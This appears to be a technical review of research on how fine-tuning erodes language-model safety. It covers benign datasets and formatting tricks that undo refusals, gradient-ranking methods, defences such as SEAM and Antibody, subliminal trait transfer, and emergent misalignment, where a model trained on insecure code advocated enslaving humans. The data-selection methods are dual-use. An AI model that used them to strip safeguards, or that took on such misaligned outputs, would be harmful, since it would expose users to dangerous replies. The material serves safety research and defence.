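If a developer projects every update away from the sensitive subspace, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss cannot move the weights along that subspace. Springer and colleagues conclude that such projection is only "a snapshot solution", citing *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), a defence that splits the weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components and trains only the latter. But their theorem concerns ordinary gradient descent that happens to start at right angles to the subspace. If we remove the second coordinate from every gradient in the example, θ₂ never moves, however large c is.

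A change in the Jacobians of the protected outputs can. Suppose safety depends on the output

s = θ₂ + kθ₁²/2

with a safety loss of ½λs². At the start, s responds only to θ₂, so F is the same as before. As θ₁ moves away from zero, s begins to respond to it as well. The table gives the leading safety loss at t = 0.4, again with λ = 100 and c = 0.5.

| k | No projection | Projection fixed at the start | Projection recomputed at every step |
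|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the middle row, the fixed projection reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, which supports the practical warning about snapshots. In the last row, it does more damage than no projection, because it removes a drift in θ₂ that would have cancelled the effect of θ₁. Recomputing the direction solves the problem in all three rows. For a real model, this means repeatedly recalculating the gradients of many outputs.

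The last row also shows that the fourth-power law can fail even when all three conditions hold. The proof bounds the safety loss from below by a t⁴ term minus a remainder of order t³, and the remainder can be larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. Springer and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they let the sensitive subspace rotate and require the curvature coupling to exceed a constant that measures the rotation. The statement in the main text omits that requirement.

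### The assumption of a perfectly safe starting model

The analysis also assumes that the starting model gives exactly the ideal distribution of replies to every safety prompt. The safety loss is then at a minimum, so its gradient is zero and no small weight change can improve safety. Real models fall short of this. For example, Qwen 7B answered some of the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues gave it, even without a jailbreak.

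If the starting model isn't at a minimum of the safety loss, the loss has a slope there, and fine-tuning changes the loss in proportion to t. Near the start of training, even a small slope can affect the loss more than curvature does. In the two-weight example, a slope of 0.01 along the first weight changes the loss by 0.01t, which is larger than the fourth-power term until t is about 0.15. This change can make the model safer or less safe, depending on the sign of the slope.

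Springer and colleagues call the assumption stronger than necessary and replace it in an appendix with a lower bound, which requires the safety loss to be at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a cubic term for every small Δθ. This still rules out a slope, because a small step downhill would make the safety loss negative by an amount proportional to the step, which the bound doesn't allow.

The assumption is true by definition if we take the starting model's own replies as the ideal. The analysis then describes how far the model departs from its original behaviour, so becoming more cautious would count as a loss, just as ceasing to refuse would.

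### Testing the overlap of finished updates

Springer and colleagues first checked whether the Fisher matrix is concentrated in a few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe replies, randomly projected each weight matrix's gradient down to 4,096 numbers, and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of this drop is automatic, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. Other researchers also find concentrated safety curvature, although *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training had made this curvature roughly a hundred times flatter in most layers.

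The second experiment compared seven fine-tuning datasets. For each fine-tuned model, an overlap score measured how strongly the finished weight change ΔW projected onto the sensitive directions:

Overlap score = (RΔW)ᵀ F (RΔW)

Here R is the random projection, ΔW is written as one long vector, and F is the Fisher matrix of the projected gradients. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average ratings were:

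| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
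| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores close to those of the openly harmful data, while SamSum, random Alpaca and GSM8K scored much lower. This supports the idea that damaging updates lie more in the sensitive directions. But the score isn't divided by the size of the update, so a dataset can also score higher just because it moves the weights farther.

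Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It requires no harmful test prompts at that stage, but a developer has to complete the fine-tuning run first because the score depends on the finished weight change.

The score also doesn't test the fourth-power law. A high value shows where the weights ended up, and they could have got there through first-order overlap from the first step, through curvature, or both. Testing the law would require recording the safety loss at many points in a run and measuring Hg. Springer and colleagues consider the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive, but for a single dataset one could estimate Hg by computing the fine-tuning gradient at the starting weights and again after a small shift along g, then dividing the difference between the two gradients by the size of the shift. The dot products of Hg with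 the 100 safety gradients would give its Fisher-weighted size.

The overlap score failed in two cases. One was LoRA, where the score had no clear relationship with the harmfulness ratings. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before training less relevant, or that second-order effects matter more. They did not test either explanation.

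The overlap score's other failure was on Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instruction examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on it raised the harmfulness rating to about 3.7 in both models, but its overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of tasks in Alpaca may explain this. Of the four datasets that were most harmful under full fine-tuning, this was the only one without bad advice or harmful answers, so the score missed the case where a warning would have been most useful.

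## Benign training data and refusals on harmful prompts

Alpaca Top 100 is one example of harmless data weakening refusals, an effect known since 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, at a cost of less than $0.20, could undo its refusals. The paper also found that benign datasets such as Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, partly undid refusals.

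### What the formula predicts

Let c be a harmful answer to the harmful prompt x′ and r a refusal, and extend the margin m from single tokens to whole replies, as the log-probability of r minus that of c. A gradient step on a benign example (x, y) then changes the margin by

Δm(x′) ≈ −η [∇L(x′, c) − ∇L(x′, r)]·∇L(x, y)

Training on benign data weakens refusals when the gradient from that data has a larger dot product with the gradient for the harmful answer than with the gradient for the refusal.

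The errors matter as well as the Jacobians. Suppose the logit kernel between the two prompts at the first token of the reply is k times the identity. If the benign answer starts with "Sure", to which the model already gave probability p, and the model gave almost no probability to "Sorry" on the benign prompt, one step lowers the margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" on the harmful prompt by ηk(1 − p). That is 0.4ηk at p = 0.6 but only 0.01ηk at p = 0.99. The most damaging benign examples should therefore have Jacobians that align with those of harmful prompts, and answers that start as a harmful answer would, but with a first token to which the model gave low probability.

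### Ranking benign examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) scored benign examples with almost the same expression as the formula. They averaged the gradients for ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and separately for the same requests paired with safe answers. Each benign example's score was the dot product of its gradient with the harmful-answer average minus its dot product with the safe-answer average. They scaled gradients to unit norm, because unscaled gradients biased the scores toward short answers, and used only the first ten tokens of each answer. For comparison, they also ranked examples by how similar their final hidden states were to those of harmful examples.

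They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on different sets of 100 examples, for 25 updates each, and gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The original model had an attack success rate of zero, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8 per cent. The table gives the rates (in per cent) after training on benign examples from Alpaca, Dolly (another general instruction dataset) and GSM8K.

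| Source | Random | Most similar hidden states | Highest gradient scores | Lowest gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 3.8 |
| Dolly | 8.2 | 31.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.0 | 18.3 | 53.4 | 19.4 |

The gradient score identified damaging examples in all three datasets. Hidden-state similarity worked best on Alpaca but failed on GSM8K, where the least similar examples did more damage (47.3 per cent) than the most similar. This fits the earlier analysis, in which similar hidden states are only one of the factors that align Jacobians. The gradient score was less reliable at the bottom of the ranking, since the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than random ones.

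Subtracting the refusal term was essential. When He and colleagues used only similarity to harmful answers, the highest-scoring examples gave lower percentages than the lowest-scoring ones on both Alpaca (46.6 against 53.1 per cent) and Dolly (4.9 against 47.9 per cent). They suspected unmeasured confounding factors, and the formula suggests that similarity to refusals is one. Suppose one example has dot products of 0.30 with the harmful answers and 0.35 with the refusals, while another has 0.10 and −0.05. The one-sided score ranks the first example higher, even though it strengthens refusals and the second weakens them.

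When the harmful reference requests were about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores asked for a list. With hate speech requests as the reference, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen list requests gave an attack success rate of 39.4 per cent, and on random mathematics examples 56.3 per cent.

An experiment on formatting gives the clearest causal evidence. He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent, although the requests were the same. Harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps, so the benign and harmful answers may share an opening that a refusal does not. The format would also explain why sets chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat did more damage than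 random ones in other models, whose Jacobians are different. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the attack success rate was 43.3 per cent with the gradient-selected Alpaca set and 25.9 per cent with a random set.

### Outliers and short answers

A ranking can work without reference to harmful prompts. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored each example by the dot product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. They reasoned that examples with long gradients are outliers for a safety-trained model and might push it towards harmful behaviour.

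More than 90 per cent of the examples this score selected had very short answers. When Guan and colleagues trained the model on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, it became much more harmful, but also less useful. After training on one-token answers, it replied to a request for an addictive medicine with only the name of a drug. They explain the increase in harmfulness by noting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If the loss is averaged over an answer's tokens, the first token has half the weight in a two-token answer and 0.5 per cent in a 200-token one. Short answers therefore concentrate the update on the opening, where the model begins either to refuse or to answer.

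To get longer answers, they added a term for answer length to the score. They then compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to rate replies from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 with the highest scores from He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 with the highest length-adjusted scores | 3.47 | 3.71 |

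The original model scored 1.18, and training on harmful examples raised this to 3.55. A score computed without harmful prompts did about as well as one computed from them. An explanation based only on the gradient's direction doesn't easily account for this. The result would make sense if training on most benign examples weakens refusals to some extent, because the examples with the largest gradients would then weaken them most.

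### Similarity to the safety-training data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether the data used for the original safety training also matters. They first sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list requests. The version submitted to a conference gives a harmfulness score of 56.3 per cent for this set, against 40.7 per cent for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. So examples that resemble one another can do more damage than examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. Gradients that point in similar directions add up over a run instead of partly cancelling.

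For the main experiment, they safety-trained the base Llama-2-7B model on refusal examples. They chose these examples either at random or by whether their hidden states were similar or dissimilar to those of the later fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after fine-tuning on two benign datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusal examples | Similar | Random | Dissimilar |
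|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |

The dissimilar refusal examples gave the best protection each time, as the formula would predict if similar hidden states meant a larger kernel between refusals and the new data. But their advantage over similar examples was only three to seven points, and in one row random selection was the worst of the three. The 10.33-point difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasise matches a run on Alpaca that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The number of refusal examples generally mattered more than their similarity. Using all 7,774 lowered the scores to 32.3 per cent for Alpaca and 29.7 per cent for SAMSum.

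### When low-ranked examples break safety too

Guo and colleagues challenge the idea that conflicting gradients are the main cause. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and of versions first given extra refusal training, on 100 Alpaca examples. In their main runs, the attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent for the original model and from zero to 85.7 per cent for a version trained on 256 extra refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

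They then compared random examples with those at the bottom of two rankings, where the gradients should do least harm:

| Extra refusal training | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful gradients | Lowest scores by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how badly safety fails but isn't necessary for it to fail. They also write that top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random examples do comparable damage. However, their published figures don't include a top-ranked set, and selecting examples by the first ranking lowered attack success by 9 to 29 points relative to random selection.

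The rankings also weaken this test. As described, the first ranking compares benign gradients only with those of harmful answers, without subtracting the refusal term, a method He and colleagues had already found unreliable. The second measures gradient length and answer length, so a low score does not mean that an example's gradient points towards refusing. A fairer test would use the two-sided score, whose bottom 100 examples from Alpaca had given only 3.8 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

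Even so, random benign examples did far more damage here than in the earlier studies, although the learning rate, batch size and number of passes were the same as in He and colleagues' work. The models, prompts and graders differed. An attack counted as successful here if GPT-4o mini judged the reply unsafe, whereas He and colleagues required the highest harmfulness rating. Training on only 100 examples also lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. A first-order prediction from the starting weights is less likely to hold when training changes the model this much. With LoRA, 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4 per cent and hardly changed the MMLU score, but 5,000 examples raised the attack success rate to 44.8 per cent.

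### A failure in the last layers?

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training teaches a model to route its internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output. To support this, they first measure the sharpness of each weight matrix, which they define as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix. In the last layer's MLP output matrix, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised sharpness by a factor of 11.2 on harmful prompts, but only by about 1.2 on science questions. In the middle layers, sharpness on harmful prompts fell.

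Lost refusals may partly explain the rise in sharpness. The Fisher matrix was computed from gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which grow as refusal becomes less likely. If the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the error at the output rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and its square grows 16-fold. Sharpness could then grow more than elevenfold without any change in the Jacobians. The science questions would show a smaller rise because the model still answered most of them correctly. But the output error affects the gradients at every layer, so its growth alone does not explain why sharpness rose at the end of the network and fell in the middle.

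They next used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. After fine-tuning, the logits for refusal tokens still rose across the layers on harmful prompts, but those for compliance tokens rose earlier and higher. The model had apparently kept a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it.

To find where this happens, they used activation patching, replacing one layer's hidden state in the fine-tuned model with the safe model's hidden state at that layer on the same harmful prompt. Patching the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's refusal margin. However, the next token's logits depend only on that hidden state, the final normalisation and the output matrix, so restoring nearly all of the margin was almost inevitable wherever the damage began. The results from earlier layers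 are more informative. Patching had less effect there, which suggests that later layers, or information they draw from other token positions, account for much of the change.

Refusals also returned with little further training. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign ones. Without further training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. These results support the view that benign fine-tuning changes how a reply begins more than it erases the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

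### A push that all benign examples share

The studies would be easier to reconcile if all benign examples pushed against refusals in a common way, for example by training the model to begin answering at once. Write the gradient of benign example i as s + d_i, where s is the average over the dataset and d_i is what is particular to that example. Let q be the gradient of the refusal margin, averaged over harmful prompts. For n examples, the first-order change in the average margin is

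Δm ≈ −ηn [q·s + average of q·d_i]

In a random sample, the individual terms nearly cancel, leaving the shared term q·s. Selecting examples by rank can make the individual terms add to the shared term or oppose it. Low-ranked examples protect refusals only if their individual terms oppose the shared term and are larger than it.

Suppose the shared push is 1 and the individual pushes in a dataset of 52,000 examples (the size of Alpaca) follow a bell curve around zero. The most extreme 100 on either side then lie about 3.2 standard deviations from the middle on average. With a perfect ranking, the average push per example would be:

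| Standard deviation of individual pushes | Top 100 | Random 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

If a push of 0.3 is enough to flip most refusals, all three sets in the first row break safety, even though the top set pushes four times as hard as the bottom one. In the second row, the bottom set strengthens refusals. Guo and colleagues' results look more like the first row, and He and colleagues' results on Alpaca look more like the second.

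Several findings suggest that training on the opening of a reply pushes the model in a similar direction across prompts. Fine-tuning on short answers weakens refusals unusually strongly, adding "1." to the training answers makes them more harmful, and starting the model's reply with an apology restores many refusals. The success of ten safety examples is also consistent with this, because a shared push toward refusal would carry over from a few harmful prompts to the rest.

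Gradient measurements give less support for a shared push. He and colleagues found that the gradients of random benign examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with those of harmful examples, and the average varied little across five samples. This consistency suggests a shared component, but the negative sign means that a small step along it makes harmful answers less likely. The margin of refusals over harmful answers would fall only if refusals lost even more probability, and He and colleagues did not report how similar the benign gradients were to refusal gradients. Yi and colleagues' cosine of 0.02 between harmless and safety gradients also counts against a strong shared push, though neither figure isolates the first token.

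One could test the idea directly by computing q·∇L(x, y) for a few hundred random benign examples, using the first token of the reply to each harmful prompt. An average that is positive and large compared with the spread would support the idea. An average near zero or negative would mean that the model loses its refusals later in the run, perhaps through the curvature that Springer and colleagues describe.

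A training experiment would be more decisive. One could leave the first few tokens of every benign answer out of the loss, or replace the answers with ones the model being fine-tuned would have given anyway, which would keep the error on the opening small. If a common opening causes the damage, random examples should do much less harm, and the ranking of what remains should matter more. If refusals decline just as quickly, either the shared push comes from elsewhere or the explanation is wrong.

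### The size of the shift in hidden states

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that measuring how far hidden states move is a poor way to monitor fine-tuning. The researchers translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages, used LoRA to train six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families on each language version, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful prompts.

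The effect of training on the same content varied with the language and the model. Before training, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2 per cent of the English prompts. It complied with 65.5 per cent after training in English, 72.0 per cent after training in Portuguese and 76.8 per cent after training in Hindi. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with English prompts barely changed after training in English, but its compliance with Portuguese prompts quadrupled after training in Portuguese.

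They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction in each model, like that of Arditi and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the way up the network. They reduced this vector to two dimensions and measured how far fine-tuning had moved it. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts accompanied the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts accompanied more refusals, and larger shifts accompanied a return towards the original behaviour. The two smallest models showed no consistent pattern. Training in English produced the largest shift in five of the six models, but often changed compliance the least.

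Hawkins and colleagues suggest that models from different families resolve uncertainty differently after a small change. A simpler reason the distance could mislead is that it ignores direction and cannot detect a shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. In the earlier two-coordinate example, moving both averages by (−1, 0) would leave their difference unchanged but lower the harmful average from 3 to 2 along the refusal direction. Benign data could cause such a shared shift, and tracking the harmful average along the original refusal direction would detect it.

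### Separating harmful and benign gradients

If benign gradients endanger refusals because they resemble harmful ones, a defence could try to make the two less alike. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, plotted gradients from 100 batches of harmful data and 100 of benign data for one attention matrix of a language model. They found that the two groups overlapped in the undefended model, and suggested that this partly explains why benign fine-tuning breaks safety.

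The plot shows only the second and third principal components, the directions with the second and third most variation. Wang and colleagues report that the groups differ clearly along the first, so the gradients are hard to tell apart in the plotted plane but not overall. Principal component analysis is also badly suited to finding a shared push, since it normally begins by subtracting the average of all the gradients.

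The SEAM defence trains a model so that harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on harmful data then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. One version of the test used harmful data from categories left out of SEAM's training. In that version, a strong attack with 1,000 harmful examples lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general benchmarks from 50.9 to 26.6 per cent.

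Because the dot product of two loss gradients is symmetric, a gradient step on benign data should also make harmful answers less likely in such a model. This prediction fits an experiment in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended model and one defended with SEAM on 2,000 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts paired with helpful answers. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 100 to 90 per cent in the undefended model, but only to 98 per cent in the SEAM model. Both models also became less likely to refuse safe prompts.

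### Shrinking harmful gradients

A defence called Antibody tries to make harmful gradients small. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, add a penalty during safety training for how much the loss on harmful answers would fall after one step of length ρ along its own gradient. To first order, this fall is ρ times the length of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks the gradient. A step on benign data can then change the harmful loss by at most

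η × ‖∇L_harm‖ × ‖∇L(x, y)‖

so the penalty could in principle protect against benign data as well as harmful data.

The second part of Antibody works during fine-tuning on the customer's data. It compares the probability of each training answer with that of a stock refusal to the same prompt, and gives more weight to examples where the training answer is more likely relative to the refusal. A harmful example gets a low weight as long as the model still gives the refusal a higher probability than the harmful answer.

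Nguyen and colleagues justify the method by extending Ren and Sutherland's formula to weighted batches. They argue that benign training barely changes the model's responses to harmful prompts because benign and harmful examples are dissimilar and the kernel between them is small. But the size of that kernel is disputed, and their test of the theory measured only gradient lengths. These did shrink, and harmful examples had shorter gradients than benign ones after Antibody's safety training.

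The main test of Antibody used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K problems, with 20 per cent harmful examples. The table compares Antibody with Booster, an earlier defence with a similar penalty, and Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples.

| Method | Harmful replies | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
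| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody's gradient penalty alone | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Gradient penalty and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Full Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The full version also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. Shrinking the gradients removed nearly half of the harmful replies, and the other two parts removed most of the rest. With AlpacaEval as the customer's task, however, 24.2 per cent of replies were still harmful, and with GSM8K, harmful replies increased once the learning rate reached 0.0001. Safety training and fine-tuning together took 6.3 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the ordinary method.

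These results are weak evidence about purely benign data. When the GSM8K set contained no harmful examples, only 2.1 per cent of replies were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0 per cent after fine-tuning with Antibody, so there was almost no damage to prevent. The weighting may not help much with benign data, because it can change how much each example counts but cannot remove an effect that all the examples share. The gradient penalty has a better chance of helping, and training on Alpaca Top 100 with and without it would be a simple test.

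## How a trait spreads from training prompts to other prompts

An interaction matrix can strengthen, rotate or reverse a push, so we usually have to compute it to tell whether training on one prompt will strengthen or weaken a trait on another. An exception is when a model learns to copy another model that started from the same weights. In that case, we can derive the sign of the effect algebraically without computing the matrix.

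### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it generate number sequences. A second model, the student, was trained on them and picked up the preference, even though the researchers had filtered out explicit references to the animal. They called this subliminal learning. The usual explanation is a theorem from the same work. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, a student that started from the same weights as the teacher moves in a direction aligned with the teacher.

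The proof is short. Let the teacher start at weights θ₀ and move by a small Δθ. Its output on an input x then changes by JΔθ, where J is the Jacobian of the output on x at θ₀. The student also starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to match the teacher's output on x, with half the squared difference as its loss. Its error is −JΔθ, so its weights change by

Δθ_S = η JᵀJΔθ

The dot product of the two weight changes is

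Δθ·Δθ_S = η (JΔθ)ᵀ(JΔθ) = η‖JΔθ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the dot product of the student's update and the teacher's update is never negative. With several imitation inputs, each adds a term of the same form. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the squared distance between the student's and teacher's weights to show that they also end up closer together if the dot product is positive and the student's step is small enough.

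To get from weights to behaviour, suppose the teacher's update was a single gradient step on a loss L_T with learning rate η_T. Then ∇L_T = −Δθ/η_T, and the student's step changes that loss by

ΔL_T ≈ ∇L_T·Δθ_S = −(η/η_T)‖JΔθ‖²

To first order, then, imitating the teacher on any input cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach the same result through products of Jacobians. If the teacher trained on x′ and the student imitates it on x, let M = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ. The teacher's update affects x through Mᵀ, and the student's update affects x′ through M, so the student's output on x′ changes by

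Δf(x′) ≈ −η η_T M Mᵀ g(x′)

where g(x′) is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its output. In the earlier two-layer network, the matrix linking (1, 2) and (1, −3) was [−4, −5; −5, −4], which reverses a push along (1, 1) and makes it nine times as long. Applied twice, it becomes [41, 40; 40, 41]. This multiplies a push along (1, 1) by 81 and leaves a push along (1, −1) as it was, so neither comes out reversed.

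The guarantee requires identical starting weights, small steps and plain gradient descent. It holds for cross-entropy against the teacher's full next-token probabilities as well as for squared error. Cross-entropy puts the matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ between Jᵀ and J, which turns the squared length into a variance, which also cannot be negative. When the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, the guarantee holds only on average.

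If the student starts from different weights, its error also includes the difference between the two models' original outputs, and its step uses its own Jacobian instead of the teacher's. The dot product is no longer between a vector and itself, so it can be positive or negative.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the loss the teacher trained on, so a student could learn the teacher's task and still move away from the teacher on some other prompt. For example, in the linear model f = θ·x, suppose the teacher's weights moved by (1, 1). The weights of a student that imitates it on (1, 0) with η = 0.1 move by (0.1, 0), which has a positive dot product with the teacher's update. But on the input (1, −2), the teacher's output fell by 1 and the student's rises by 0.1.

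The theorem also covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement near the shared starting weights. The paper notes that a teacher that has moved farther gives a clearer signal at first, but a student training for many steps may recover a smaller share of the teacher's movement. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested whether the alignment lasts, using small image classifiers and 100 random seeds. Li and colleagues describe the alignment in that work as weak and noisy at each step but enough to accumulate over a run. They saw the same pattern in their own classifiers. They explain it by arguing that the non-negative part adds up while the other terms average out, but they assume this averaging rather than prove it.

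### Matched and mismatched starting models

Cloud and colleagues introduced the cleanest test, which uses a digit classifier with extra outputs that play no part in the task. A teacher network learns to classify digits. A student network then learns to reproduce only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. In the version by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.2 per cent of real digits correctly, while one with different starting weights classified 9.5 per cent correctly, which is about chance. Freezing everything below the output layer reduced accuracy to 8.4 per cent, so the effect must come through the shared lower weights.

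Li and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer cats, then trained a fresh copy of the model on number sequences generated by this teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of replies, against 2.9 per cent for a student of an unbiased teacher. In a further comparison, random numbers transferred the preference best (90.8 per cent), followed by gibberish (63.1) and answers to medical questions (34.3). They argue that less structured inputs link to more of the model's features and so give a larger kernel. But they did not measure the kernel in the language model, and it isn't obvious why gibberish should link to fewer features than numbers.

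Tang and colleagues tested how much it matters that the teacher and student share initial weights and pretraining data. They used small open models, Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with about a billion, because researchers can vary the two factors separately in these models. Students trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal, and control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability, in percentage points, among those students. "Different data" means a different order for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo.

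| Teacher and student share | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The theorem requires the two models to have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, and only the first row meets that condition. Models that start pretraining with the same random weights end it with different ones if they see the data in a different order. Transfer is by far the strongest in the first row, as the theorem would suggest, but it still occurs in the others. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. For language models, a shared start makes transfer likely,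 but preferences can spread without it, so Li and colleagues are wrong to call it a strict prerequisite.

The cross-model effects are often small, and the strongest ones in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Other experiments showed no such effect. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on unrelated answers from a teacher built on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after the same training, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

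Sharing all the weights doesn't ensure a large effect either. When Tang and colleagues started both teacher and student from the same Pythia pretraining checkpoint, transfer was weak for earlier checkpoints and rose sharply for late ones, even though the early teachers had already learned the preference almost perfectly. The squared length in the theorem can be close to zero if the teacher's update barely changes its outputs on numbers, and it can be positive without much effect on the prompts that ask about animals.

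### Emergent misalignment

Most fine-tuning data doesn't come from a teacher with the same starting weights, so the interaction matrix acts only once and can have any effect. A trait may still spread widely. In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly in one narrow domain makes it behave badly in others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the first reported case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code then advocated enslaving humans. In the paper's own experiments, four open models were trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and 17 to 35 per cent of their sampled answers to general questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same domains, the rate was at most 0.4 per cent.

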